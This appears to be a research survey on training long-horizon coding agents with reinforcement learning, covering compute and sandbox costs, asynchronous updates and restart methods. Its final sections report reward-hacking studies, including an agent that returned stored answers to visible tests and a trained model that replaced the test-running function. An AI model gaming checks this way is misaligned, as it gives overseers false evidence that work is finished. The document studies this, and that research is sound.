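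Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. After 200 steps the record is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 20 million tokens in total because it rereads the record at each step. After 100 steps the total would be about 5 million, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the reading. Harnesses limit this growth by summarizing or dropping old material when the record gets too long.

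Mechanize's 500,000 tokens and SWE-Marathon's 27.2 million measure different things, because Mechanize counted the length of the record, while SWE-Marathon counted every token the model processed, including repeats. Token use also depends on the harness. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.40 million tokens per attempt in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex.

Repeated input usually costs less than new input because the server can keep its earlier calculations and process only what has changed. The table shows what SWE-Marathon's token counts would cost at Claude Opus 4.8's list prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. The last column assumes that 95% of the input is cached and costs a tenth of the normal price, or $0.50 per million tokens. The table also assumes that written text makes up 0.5% of each attempt's tokens, which is the overall share.

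| Attempt | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 7.6 million | $39 | $6 |
| Mean | 27.2 million | $139 | $23 |
| Largest | 877.4 million | $4,480 | $749 |

Caching cuts the cost of an average attempt by about five sixths. A group of 64 average attempts would cost about $1,500 with caching and $8,900 without it, while Mechanize's figure is $480. If the developer's own cost is a third of the list price, the cached figure falls to about $500, close to Mechanize's. The agreement is partly luck, because Mechanize used a higher price, which raised its figure, and ignored repeated reading, which lowered it.

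The mean is the better guide for a budget because a few very long attempts account for much of the spending. The largest attempt used as many tokens as 32 average ones.

Training systems can't always maintain a high caching rate. *WAR* (2026), a paper on scheduling attempts during training, reports that the stored calculations for one long attempt can grow to tens of gigabytes of GPU memory. When memory runs short, the server may have to interrupt some attempts and later reread their records from the start. Updating the model during an attempt can also make the attempt's stored calculations out of date.

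### Sandboxes that mostly wait

The sandbox is mostly idle while the model reads and writes. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports processor use on the platform that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses for training and evaluation. One unit of the platform has around 160 machines and runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. About 90% of sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested.

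Most sandboxes were also short-lived. In early 2026, the median lifetime was 17.4 minutes for containers, which share the host's operating system, and 15.5 minutes for microVMs, small virtual machines with stronger isolation. For both, the longest-lived 1% lasted over three hours. These figures suggest that multi-hour attempts were a small minority of DeepSeek's workload, but they cover many kinds of work, so they don't show how long attempts at the hardest coding tasks last.

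Because the sandboxes are rarely busy at the same time, DeepSeek can run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. Memory is harder to share, since a waiting sandbox still keeps its files and running programs in memory. If another job takes over the GPUs, thousands of sandboxes may occupy memory without making progress, so the platform pauses them and reclaims some of that memory.

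Starting sandboxes also takes a lot of time and computing resources. A single job can request up to 32,000 of them at once, each with its own software. In a test with 8,192 containers, downloading every software image in full beforehand made the whole job take 1.7 times as long as loading files when the agents needed them. A long attempt gets more work done per sandbox startup, but it holds memory for longer.

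*Orchard* (Peng, Yao et al., 2026) compares April 2026 hourly prices for small sandboxes, and *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) compares September prices for sandboxes twice as large.

| Provider | 2 virtual processors, 8 GiB of memory | 4 virtual processors, 16 GiB of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Own system on interruptible cloud machines | $0.022 | – |
| Own system on ordinary cloud machines | $0.109 | $0.097 |
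| Northflank or Morph | – | $0.200 |
| Prime Intellect | – | $0.360 |
| Daytona or E2B | $0.230 | $0.461 |
| Modal | $0.335 | $0.668 |
| Runloop | – | $0.835 |

The two comparisons agree closely on commercial prices, since Daytona, E2B and Modal charge about twice as much for twice the resources. The self-run systems differ in cost because Liu and colleagues let sandboxes share processors and memory. Each sandbox may use up to four virtual processors but reserves only a quarter of one. If all the sandboxes reached their limits together, the pool could supply only about a quarter of what they would need.

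The commercial prices assume the customer reserves the full resources throughout. Some providers stop charging for processors and memory while a sandbox is paused, so the real gap may be smaller. Interruptible machines are cheap because the cloud company can take them back, which is a greater risk to a ten-hour attempt than to a ten-minute one.

At the prices for the larger size, the sandbox for a ten-hour attempt costs between $0.97 and $8.35. That is much less than the tokens for an average SWE-Marathon attempt, which cost $23 to $139.

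With a small model, the sandbox can cost more than the GPUs. Liu and colleagues used eight B200 GPUs for a 70-hour run of about 139,000 attempts. At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, the GPUs would cost $2,800, or two cents per attempt. Renting the run's 252 sandboxes for the same period would cost between $1,709 and $14,718. The researchers avoided almost all of the rental cost by running the sandboxes on spare processors in the GPU machine. Their attempts averaged less than eight minutes, so the critic's estimate of $0.10 per attempt is high enough for some training with short attempts.

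### Grading and idle GPUs

Grading with tests mostly adds some sandbox time. A model judge costs more, although it usually needs to read the record of an attempt only once. In the 200-step example, the judge would read 200,000 tokens, about 1% of what the agent read. The judge can still cost more than the agent if it is a much larger model. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model, but used Qwen-3.8-Max, a strong proprietary model, to summarize every attempt and judge its phases when awarding a bonus for valuable late work.

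Waiting can waste more compute than grading uses. In synchronous training, the model isn't updated until every attempt in the batch has finished, so GPUs that finish early sit idle. Others run inefficiently because they process only a few remaining attempts at a time. Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *TIDE* that these two losses together wasted 17–40% of GPU-hours on maths problems and database queries, even though these tasks were much shorter than multi-hour coding tasks.

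Coding attempts also vary widely in running time. On one coding task, the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median, according to *Heddle* (2026). In *Libra* (2026), the longest 10% of attempts at a set of coding tasks accounted for more than half of the total time.

Large batches make a long wait more likely. Suppose a batch has 32 tasks with eight attempts each, and 1% of attempts take over three hours, as with DeepSeek's sandboxes. If attempt lengths are independent, 92% of batches would have at least one attempt that takes over three hours. The updates for those batches would wait that long, although half of the attempts would finish in under 20 minutes.

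Using more GPUs to run the attempts may not stop them from taking up most of the time. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, *PEARL* (2026) found that running the attempts took 81.8% of the total time, even though it had four times as many GPUs as updating the model.

### Which long attempts a developer can afford

With a fixed budget, more attempts per task means fewer tasks. At $23 per attempt, $1 million pays for about 43,000 attempts. That is enough for about 670 tasks with 64 attempts each, or 5,400 tasks with eight attempts each.

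Small groups allow more variety but often miss rare successes. If an agent passes a task 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of including a pass, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. With a pass-or-fail reward, the agent learns nothing from a group without a pass, even though that group costs as much as any other. Barber and Denain found that buyers wanted pass rates of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer who can afford only eight attempts per task needs tasks that the agent passes more often, and these will usually be easier and shorter.

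Variety in the training tasks also seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of tasks from 1,000 to 8,000, scores rose steadily on both benchmarks they used. Models given the larger sets may also have received more training, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

The limits of 20 and 40 hours were affordable partly because the model was small enough to train on 32 GPUs. Even so, eight attempts at each of 8,000 tasks make 64,000 attempts. At 3.56 hours each, the trained model's average on the FrontierSWE benchmark, they would use about 228,000 sandbox-hours. This would cost between $22,000 and $190,000 at the hourly prices for the larger sandboxes.

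Calendar time is just as limiting. With 32 tasks per update, one pass through the 8,000 tasks takes 250 updates. If every update had to wait for an attempt that used its full 20 hours, the pass would take almost seven months. Training on attempts this long is therefore hardly practical unless updates can happen while the slowest attempts are still running.

Many developers set much lower limits instead. Liu and colleagues stopped any attempt that reached 100 turns or 131,072 tokens and gave it no reward. Under the same turn limit, an attempt that needed several hundred steps to succeed, the kind Marathoner was built to encourage, could never earn a reward. The limit saves money, but it also encourages agents to submit early.

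Some training systems leave out long attempts even without a strict limit. RollPacker starts more attempts than it needs, trains on those that finish first and postpones the rest to a later update. Jacob and colleagues object that this changes the mix of attempts the model learns from. Early updates would contain too many quick successes and failures, and the attempts in which an agent kept working would come in later updates.

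## Ways to get more training from each expensive attempt

An attempt that takes hours may teach the model nothing if every attempt at the same task fails, if its result arrives too late to use, or if an interruption destroys it partway through. Developers have found ways to reduce each of these losses.

### Choosing tasks the agent sometimes passes

If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, the probability that all *G* attempts in a group fail is (1 − *p*)^*G*, and the probability that they all pass is *p*^*G*. Neither outcome provides a training signal for GRPO, so the table shows how often a group contains at least one pass and one failure.

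| Pass rate | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (one in 128) | 6% | 39% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 30% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 70% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |

On hard tasks, the same number of attempts produces more useful groups when spread over several tasks than when spent on one. At a 2% pass rate, 64 attempts split evenly across eight tasks give 1.2 useful groups on average, while 64 attempts at one task give 0.73. A larger group only makes the agent more likely to learn something from that particular task.

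In interviews by Barber and Denain, buyers wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, which suits groups of 64 much better than groups of eight. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. A group of eight attempts at that pass rate is still useful 94% of the time, so the reason is presumably that the agent has less left to learn from the task. The same person suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because tasks the agent can't do at first may become learnable later.

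A developer can also measure which tasks are useful for training. *TreeFlex* (2026) describes a project that kept only tasks on which some earlier attempts had passed and others had failed. This left 217 of 500 tasks for one training method and 191 for another.

When a model fails every attempt at a task, the fault may lie in the tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited tasks from SWE-Gym, a public collection of coding tasks. A 9-billion-parameter model tried each of 512 sampled tasks eight times and failed 77 of them every time. Of those 77, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes passed.

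They then replaced the 77 tasks with ones that the model sometimes passed. The share of groups in which every attempt failed fell from 20.7% to 8.3%, but the trained model was no better than the one trained on the original sample. Averaged over two benchmarks, it improved on the untrained model by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the original sample. Training on tasks that had passed the audit improved the model by 3.9 points, although the mix of difficulty was about the same as in the original sample. The study covers one small model with three training runs per set, so the difference between 0.9 and 1.4 could easily be due to chance.

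The audit also shows why a developer shouldn't drop every task with a zero pass rate. During training, the agent passed previously unsolved tasks in 7.6% of attempts when the audit had found no flaw in them, and in only 0.8% when it had.

### Updating the model while slow attempts run

Even a well-chosen task can hold up training if every update has to wait for the slowest attempt. *Asynchronous* training avoids this by letting some attempts continue while the model learns from others. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on the model of that name, says the company now uses asynchronous training for nearly all its reinforcement learning.

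*MOLT* (2026) describes a typical system. The trainer builds each update from groups that have already finished, so a slow attempt delays only its own group. After an update, the system briefly pauses the attempts in progress, loads the new version of the model and resumes them. A single long attempt can therefore come from several versions of the model.

This mixture complicates learning because an older version may have made choices that the current version would rarely make. MOLT's system records the probability of each token when the model writes it. During the update, it weights the token by its current probability divided by the recorded one. If the probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, the token counts half as much.

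The correction doesn't remove every drawback of using old data. In experiments on maths problems, *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that allowing a larger gap between model versions slowed early learning. Some of the gap builds up while a finished attempt waits for the trainer, and better scheduling can reduce that part. But the gap also grows while a long attempt is still running.

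The Arctic-SWE system of Liu and colleagues illustrates both problems. It discards any attempt that falls more than four updates behind. At one point, one of its six model servers had 186 requests while the others had eight each. A group can't enter training until all its attempts finish, so slow attempts on the busy server made whole groups too old to use. Sending each group to the least busy server cut discarded attempts from 27 to 0.8 per update and the time per update from 22 to 11.6 minutes.

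However, if updates kept coming every 11.6 minutes, a three-hour attempt would span about 15 of them and always exceed the limit. Training on multi-hour attempts needs a looser limit, less frequent updates or a way to use part of an old attempt.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) takes the last of these approaches. Its training system tracks the age of each token and excludes from the update only those that are too old. The oldest tokens come from the start of an attempt, so a very long attempt would mainly train the agent's later decisions, including when to submit.

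Quick attempts finish first and dominate the early updates. To counter this, Solar's developers also generate several times as many attempts as one update needs before making the first update, which gives long attempts time to finish.

A training system also needs a rule for unfinished attempts. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a system in which interrupting an attempt to update the model doesn't end the attempt or give it a reward, and the unfinished part can't be used for training. The agent therefore isn't penalized for being partway through its work, as it might be at a time limit. However, an optional filter for old data discards a whole group of attempts if any one of them is too old. This keeps the comparison within each group intact, but it can waste several other long attempts.

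*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that trains on single attempts instead of comparing several attempts at the same task, so training doesn't have to wait for a whole group of attempts to finish.

### Keeping an attempt through an interruption

At DeepSeek, other jobs routinely take over a training run's GPUs, sometimes when an agent is hours into its work. The sandbox keeps the agent's files, but to resume, the system also needs the record of what the agent has done and the software that connects the model to the sandbox.

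In earlier versions of DeepSeek's training system, that software ran in the same interruptible job as the model, so an interruption destroyed it. To recover, the system replayed a log of the agent's commands. It reused the recorded results of finished commands, because rerunning some commands would change the outcome. For example, a command that adds a line to a file would add it again.

Since DeepSeek-V4.1, Huang and colleagues have run the whole agent loop on DSec, outside the interruptible GPU job. One sandbox holds the harness and its tools, and a separate container manages the attempt. Together they hold the complete state, so a restarted GPU job can reconnect and continue without replaying commands.

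DSec pauses a container during an interruption by freezing the running programs and moving memory they aren't using to disk. For a microVM, it saves the memory and running state in a snapshot, then shuts the machine down. The next request to a paused sandbox restarts it automatically.

Huang and colleagues didn't evaluate this part of DSec, so they give no figure for the work it saves. It should help long attempts much more than short ones. If interruptions came at random, once every ten hours on average, they would affect about 1% of eight-minute attempts and 39% of five-hour ones.

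### SPROUT: restarting from a point inside a failed attempt

Saved states can also help an agent that has failed. Many failed attempts contain a lot of good work, which a fresh attempt has to repeat. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole repositories from a specification, 95 of 121 failed submissions passed at least 90% of the hidden tests. Milestone rewards, such as those of Cui and colleagues, can give partial credit for this work. Liu and colleagues instead keep the pass-or-fail reward and use their method, SPROUT, to try to turn the failure into a pass.

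For each training task, it works as follows:

1. Two attempts, called roots, start from the original task. After every turn, the system saves the changes to the sandbox's disk together with the conversation so far. The agent may not leave programs running in the background, so the system doesn't need to save the memory.
2. The verifier grades both roots.
3. The model being trained, working from a different prompt, reviews the roots and picks points to restart from. If both failed, it uses the verifier's feedback, such as which tests failed, to choose the points and suggest a correction for each.
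4. The system restores the files and conversation at those points in fresh sandboxes and runs three branches from each root. If both roots failed, each branch begins with a corrective turn that the model writes from the suggestion. The agent then continues without further guidance. If either root passed, the branches get no corrective turn.
5. The verifier grades the six branches, and the model learns from all eight attempts. The training text includes the corrective turn but not the feedback, the review or the suggestion.

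The last step is meant to teach the model to make the correction unprompted. Liu and colleagues also considered putting the suggestion in a message to the agent, but the agent tended to recite the message or quote test names from it. Once they removed the message for training, the agent's replies to it no longer made sense.

SPROUT also changes how the reward becomes an advantage. When both roots fail, a successful branch gets an advantage of +1 and a failed branch gets 0. The roots are still scored against the whole group, so if only one of the six branches passes, each root gets −0.38. The first successful branch from a root reinforces its whole path, including the part it inherited. Later successful branches from the same root reinforce only the steps they added.

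To test the method, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 2,115 coding tasks, chosen for their long reference solutions. They trained a second copy on the same tasks with ordinary GRPO, using eight independent attempts per task.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard (51 tasks) | DeepSWE benchmark (113 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% | – |
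| After GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% | 3.77 hours |
| After SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% | 2.28 hours |

SPROUT improved on the untrained model on all three benchmarks, though the gain on DeepSWE was equivalent to only four more tasks out of 113. GRPO made the model worse on two of the three, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why. A better-tuned GRPO run might have closed part of the gap with SPROUT. The separate *Arctic-SWE* paper warns that new methods can look better than they are when the baseline is poorly tuned. The table also gives only one score for each method on each benchmark, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

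SPROUT cut the time per update by 39.5%. With 32 tasks per update, one pass through the 2,115 tasks would take about six days instead of ten. Much of the saving should come from reusing earlier work, but SPROUT also saves time by starting four branches from each root and keeping only the first three to finish. On long tasks, this may discard the branch in which the agent worked hardest.

### How far the search depends on the verifier

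Liu and colleagues also ran a version of the search without training the model. On DeepSWE, Qwen3.8-27B passed 37.2% of tasks in one attempt and 78.6% when it could make up to seven branches with the verifier's feedback. The higher figure counts a task as solved if any attempt passes, so it doesn't measure what the model can do alone. Much of the increase came from having more tries, since four independent attempts solved 71.7%, but the search used less than half as many tokens as those four attempts. After training, the model working alone solved 40.7%.

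With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full search solved 85.8% of the DeepSWE tasks, compared with 42.5% for a single attempt. The search's solve rate fell to 53.1% when the reviewing model received only each attempt's pass-or-fail result, and to 49.6% when branches began without a corrective turn. Both reduced versions also ran only about half as many branches, so the missing guidance may not explain the whole drop.

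Learning from one failure before trying again also helped. In another comparison with Luna, up to eight rounds of one branch each solved 91.2% of tasks, while one round of eight branches solved 76.1% and used more tokens. SPROUT's training uses only one round of branches. Adding more would make each update slower, because rounds have to run one after another.

### FC-SWE: a second try from the beginning

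*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a different kind of recovery. When a submission fails, the system restores the repository to its original state and starts a new attempt. The agent sees its failed code change and the verifier's error messages, and it can keep, revise or discard the earlier solution.

Training starts with eight independent attempts at each task and adds a second try after each failure, so GRPO compares up to 16 attempts in a group. Each attempt keeps its own reward. An agent that fails and then succeeds gets 0 for the first submission and 1 for the second, so a careless first submission still counts against it.

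When the researchers instead gave both attempts the final result, the share of tasks solved within two tries fell from 54.8% to 51.8%. But they evaluated each version only once, and at different points in training.

Qwen3.5-4B was trained on 4,518 tasks and tested on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The last two columns show how often a second attempt succeeded after the first failed, either with feedback or starting fresh without it.

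| Model | First try | Within two tries, with feedback | Recovery with feedback | Recovery without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| After GRPO | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| After FC-SWE | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% | 17.0% |

The untrained model and the one trained with GRPO both recovered from a failed first try more often when they started afresh than when they were given feedback. The model trained with FC-SWE recovered more often with it, so that model did learn to use feedback. But the practical gain over GRPO is smaller than it looks from the two-try scores. Without feedback on its second try, the GRPO model solves about 50.3% of tasks within two tries, compared with 52.8% for FC-SWE. Most of that difference was already there on the first try.

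The second tries alone explain part of the improvement on the first try. When Liufu and colleagues kept the second tries during training but removed the information about the failure, the model solved 40.4% of tasks on its first try. The second tries also made FC-SWE use more compute than GRPO, and the researchers didn't test GRPO with an equal budget. They used 100 of the 500 test tasks to help choose which saved version of the model to report.

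### Recovery without outside help

The feedback in FC-SWE comes from the benchmark's own tests, which an agent in normal use doesn't have. Learning to recover from a reported failure could still be useful when a user or an automated test system reports one. But the agent practises recovery only after it has submitted its work and something else has found the fault. It also retries in a clean repository, so it doesn't have to undo damage from its first try. The higher first-try score is the only evidence that the training helps an agent working alone.

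SPROUT comes closer to teaching recovery within one attempt, because it trains on text that looks like one continuous attempt with no outside feedback. The benchmark scores after training also come from the model working alone. But the verifier still influenced the corrective turns. Although a judge rejects any turn that mentions hidden tests, a turn could still contain a choice the agent couldn't have discovered from the task and the code, and training on that turn would teach the model to guess.

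Where the branch begins also matters. In the search experiments, the model is prompted to restart from a point before the decisive mistake. From there, the agent learns to make a better choice, but it doesn't practise noticing a mistake that is already in its files. An agent in normal use has no saved state to return to unless its harness provides one. To practise repairing its own work, the agent would need training branches that start after the mistake, with the faulty code still in place and no message from the verifier.

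Neither method has been tested on whether it stops agents from submitting too early. Late in FC-SWE's training, attempts averaged 62.0 turns with tool calls, compared with 60.4 under GRPO, so the higher scores didn't come from much longer attempts. Each attempt was also limited to 30 minutes, so it is unclear whether the same training would help an agent that has been working for several hours.

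## How incomplete tests change what counts as finished

Training rewards an agent for reaching a state that the verifier accepts, which may fall short of what the instruction asked for. Suppose a file converter has to handle empty files, but no test includes one. An attempt that handles them gets the same reward as one that doesn't, so GRPO gives both the same advantage. Handling empty files also takes time, so an agent that does it is slightly more likely to reach the time limit and score zero. Training can therefore teach an agent to persist until its work would pass the tests, then stop with the task unfinished.

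### A simple model of missing behaviour

Let *c* be the probability that the tests catch any one missing behaviour, and *k* the number of behaviours an attempt leaves out. If the tests catch each omission independently, the attempt passes with probability

(1 − *c*)^*k*

If *c* is 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration, an attempt passes 40% of the time with one omission, 16% with two and 6.4% with three. In this model, weak tests usually reject work with many omissions but often accept work that is nearly complete. They also make early submission more attractive in the stopping model, because work with one omission has a 40% chance of passing, compared with 5% if *c* were 0.95.

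Real omissions are rarely independent, because people who write tests tend to miss related behaviours together. If the tests catch every omission in half of the tasks and only 20% in the other half, they still catch 60% on average, but attempts with several omissions pass much more often than they would if the omissions were independent.

| Behaviours missing | Pass rate if *c* is 0.6 for every task | Pass rate if *c* is 1 for half the tasks and 0.2 for the rest |
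|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 32% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 25.6% |

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler with a shared blind spot of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, and it passes all of the more than 900 programs in a well-known gcc test suite. That suite checks whether valid programs produce the right output. When Zhao and colleagues tried invalid programs, the compiler accepted many that gcc rejects, such as one that declares the same variable twice. They list eight kinds of error it missed. If *c* were 0.6 and the omissions were independent, a compiler missing all eight checks would pass less than 0.1% of the time. This compiler passes every time because the gcc suite never tests for those errors. The agent that extended the WebAssembly interpreter had the same blind spot in its own test loop.

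Wrong programs that pass the tests can also cluster in particular tasks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 short Python exercises with about three tests each, then rechecked the passing programs with about 100 other tests per exercise. On the 77 exercises where a check before training had found wrong programs that passed, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other exercises. A wrong program that passes once will pass every time, so the mistaken reward doesn't average out over training as a random grading error would.

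### How often tests accept wrong work

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the reported issue. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, so the rate depends on the model as well as the tests. These figures show how often models can fool the tests when asked to, not how often agents submit wrong work in practice.

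To study ordinary attempts, Rajan took 873 from the data used to train an open coding agent. All had passed their tests, which was the condition for including them. Rajan ran each patch beside the original fix, and 19.4% behaved differently on a case that the issue described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results, but a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One of these wrong fixes loaded only 400 of a program's 589 lexers, the components that split source code into its parts, yet it was included in the training data as a success.

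Zhang and colleagues found a higher rate in their audit of SWE-Gym, where 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches broke something that had worked before. They couldn't determine whether another 37.3% were correct. A small model wrote these patches, and the audit looked for damage beyond the reported issue, so the rate isn't comparable with Rajan's. On the newer DeepSWE benchmark, Rajan's model reviewers judged only 12 of 1,344 passing patches to be wrong.

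### SpecBench: single features and their combinations

The parts of a larger program can interact in more ways, and tests of separate parts can miss these interactions. Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure this problem. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent writes a whole program. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel.

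The visible tests check one feature at a time and the hidden tests check combinations. For a database, the visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately. A hidden test may do all three in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, and the reference solution passes both suites. The benchmark's main measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

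gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

A program that passes all the visible tests but only 60% of the hidden ones has what Zhao and colleagues call a reward hacking gap of 40 percentage points.

The paper reports that agents pass nearly all the visible tests regardless of model, but their scores on hidden tests vary widely. According to the abstract, the gap between visible and hidden scores grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives about 27 points, and for the 90th percentile, which describes the worst runs rather than the typical one. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

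The agents ran inside an outer program that repeatedly prompted them to improve the code. Zhao and colleagues compared three such programs, none of which was reliably best. AIDE can branch from the version of the code with the best visible score. Linear improves one version step by step and returns the last result, while Autoresearch also works on one version but returns the best result found. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had a gap of 43–48 points with all three. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch and its best hidden score with AIDE. OpenCode, an open-source harness that ran several other models, had its largest gap with AIDE.

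Longer search didn't close the gap either. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap grew in the later steps, and the worst gaps often did too. The paper also reprints results from earlier work on speeding up GPU code. In that work, the share of tasks with a better visible score exceeded the share with a real improvement by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Much of the agents' extra work improved only what the visible tests measured.

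Selection by test score can discard honest work, as it did in the C compiler task. During one search, Codex wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a program that recognized the visible tests and returned stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the second program because it only compared visible scores. Reinforcement learning with the same tests as the reward would also favour it.

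### Does the gap measure reward hacking?

Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. Agents more often wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count this failure towards the reward hacking gap, although they say the agent wasn't deliberately hacking.

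Lack of ability could produce the same gap without any dishonesty. Suppose an agent builds three features, and each works in 90% of new situations, independently of the others. The agent would pass a test of one feature 90% of the time and a test of all three 73% of the time. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation.

Zhao and colleagues partly tested the alternatives by adding combination tests to the visible suite, which should shrink the gap if an agent has the ability and lacks only the incentive. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks, which suggests that the agents found the combinations hard to implement. The database result is also imprecise, because the task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about nine points.

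A small gap can also mislead, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero, just as a perfect one does. Some compilers in the study had no gap because they didn't work at all. The hidden pass rate is therefore a better measure of how complete a program is, while the gap is more useful for showing how far the agent's own test report overstates its progress.

SpecBench shows that agents can get high scores on visible tests with incomplete programs. Because it only evaluates models that are already trained, it doesn't show whether training with weak tests caused this.

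### Experiments that train on weak tests

Researchers can test that directly by training two copies of a model and changing only the verifier. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and logic puzzles about trains. The model sees descriptions of several trains, is told which ones travel east, and must state a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east".

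The weak verifier checked only whether the answer gave the right direction for each train, so a list of the eastbound trains passed just as a rule did. The strict verifier renamed the trains before checking, so a list of names no longer works but a rule about red cars still does.

In the copy trained with the weak verifier, the two measures of reward rose together until about step 250. The weak verifier's reward then kept rising while the strict measure levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the copy trained with the strict verifier, the difference stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the weak verifier caused the shortcut, although the comparison uses only one training run for each verifier.

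Models that had finished training showed a similar pattern. On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini used no such shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Most came on the harder puzzles. The model used more shortcuts when it reasoned for longer, so they aren't a sign of laziness in the ordinary sense.

*Steering RL Training* reports an even larger effect on programming problems. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in an environment where submitted code could replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit this flaw in 0.09% of attempts. After training, it successfully exploited the flaw without solving the problem in about 79% of attempts on evaluation problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the function anyway. A copy trained in an environment without the flaw almost never replaced the function.

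Other experiments found little or no harm from incomplete tests. Zhang trained small models for 400 steps with either the three original tests per exercise or the roughly 100 extra tests. On new problems, the models trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher, and the difference is below 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Among the programs rewarded under the original tests, the share that failed the extra tests stayed at about 15% throughout training. Roughly half of those programs were wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests. Two other small models gave similar results on average, and doubling their training to 800 steps didn't increase the share of rewarded programs that were wrong.

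In a comparison closer to ordinary agent training, Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter coding agent on audited SWE-Gym tasks, with and without new tests that caught a quarter of the incorrect patches the original tests had passed. Training with the new tests lowered the reward on the affected tasks by 13 points, but regrading the other agent's patches with those tests lowered it by about as much. The stricter tests changed the grades but didn't detectably change the agent's performance on new tasks. Three quarters of the incorrect patches still earned rewards, so the experiment doesn't show what complete tests would do.

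EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce reward hacking on purpose. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable flaw and used them to train models with many forms of reinforcement learning. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

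One likely reason the results differ is that the same trick works on many tasks in some studies but not in others. In *Steering RL Training*, one method earned the reward on every problem, and the prompt named the function to replace. In EleutherAI's work, the flaws varied from problem to problem. In Zhang's exercises, wrong programs passed because of different small gaps in the tests. On the exercise that produced the most persistent wrong passes, the 55 programs the audit confirmed as wrong were all different, and the untrained models already made the same errors. GRPO rewarded those errors, but the model could not learn a general method from them.

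If tests for long tasks regularly miss rare cases, submitting once the main features work may be a more general shortcut that saves an agent effort on many different tasks. The agent needs no access to the grader to do this, and it doesn't look like cheating. None of these experiments measured this habit, because most used single answers or short tasks and none recorded how much achievable work the agent left undone.

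Task difficulty may also affect how quickly a model learns to pursue a hidden reward. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model wrote short texts that had to meet several rules, and it received a hidden reward for using the word "silver". When the model had to meet every rule to earn the main reward, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" appeared in half of its texts after 38 training steps. Reaching that level took 58 or 77 steps when the model received partial credit and could improve gradually, and 47 steps when it had an easy rule that it always met.

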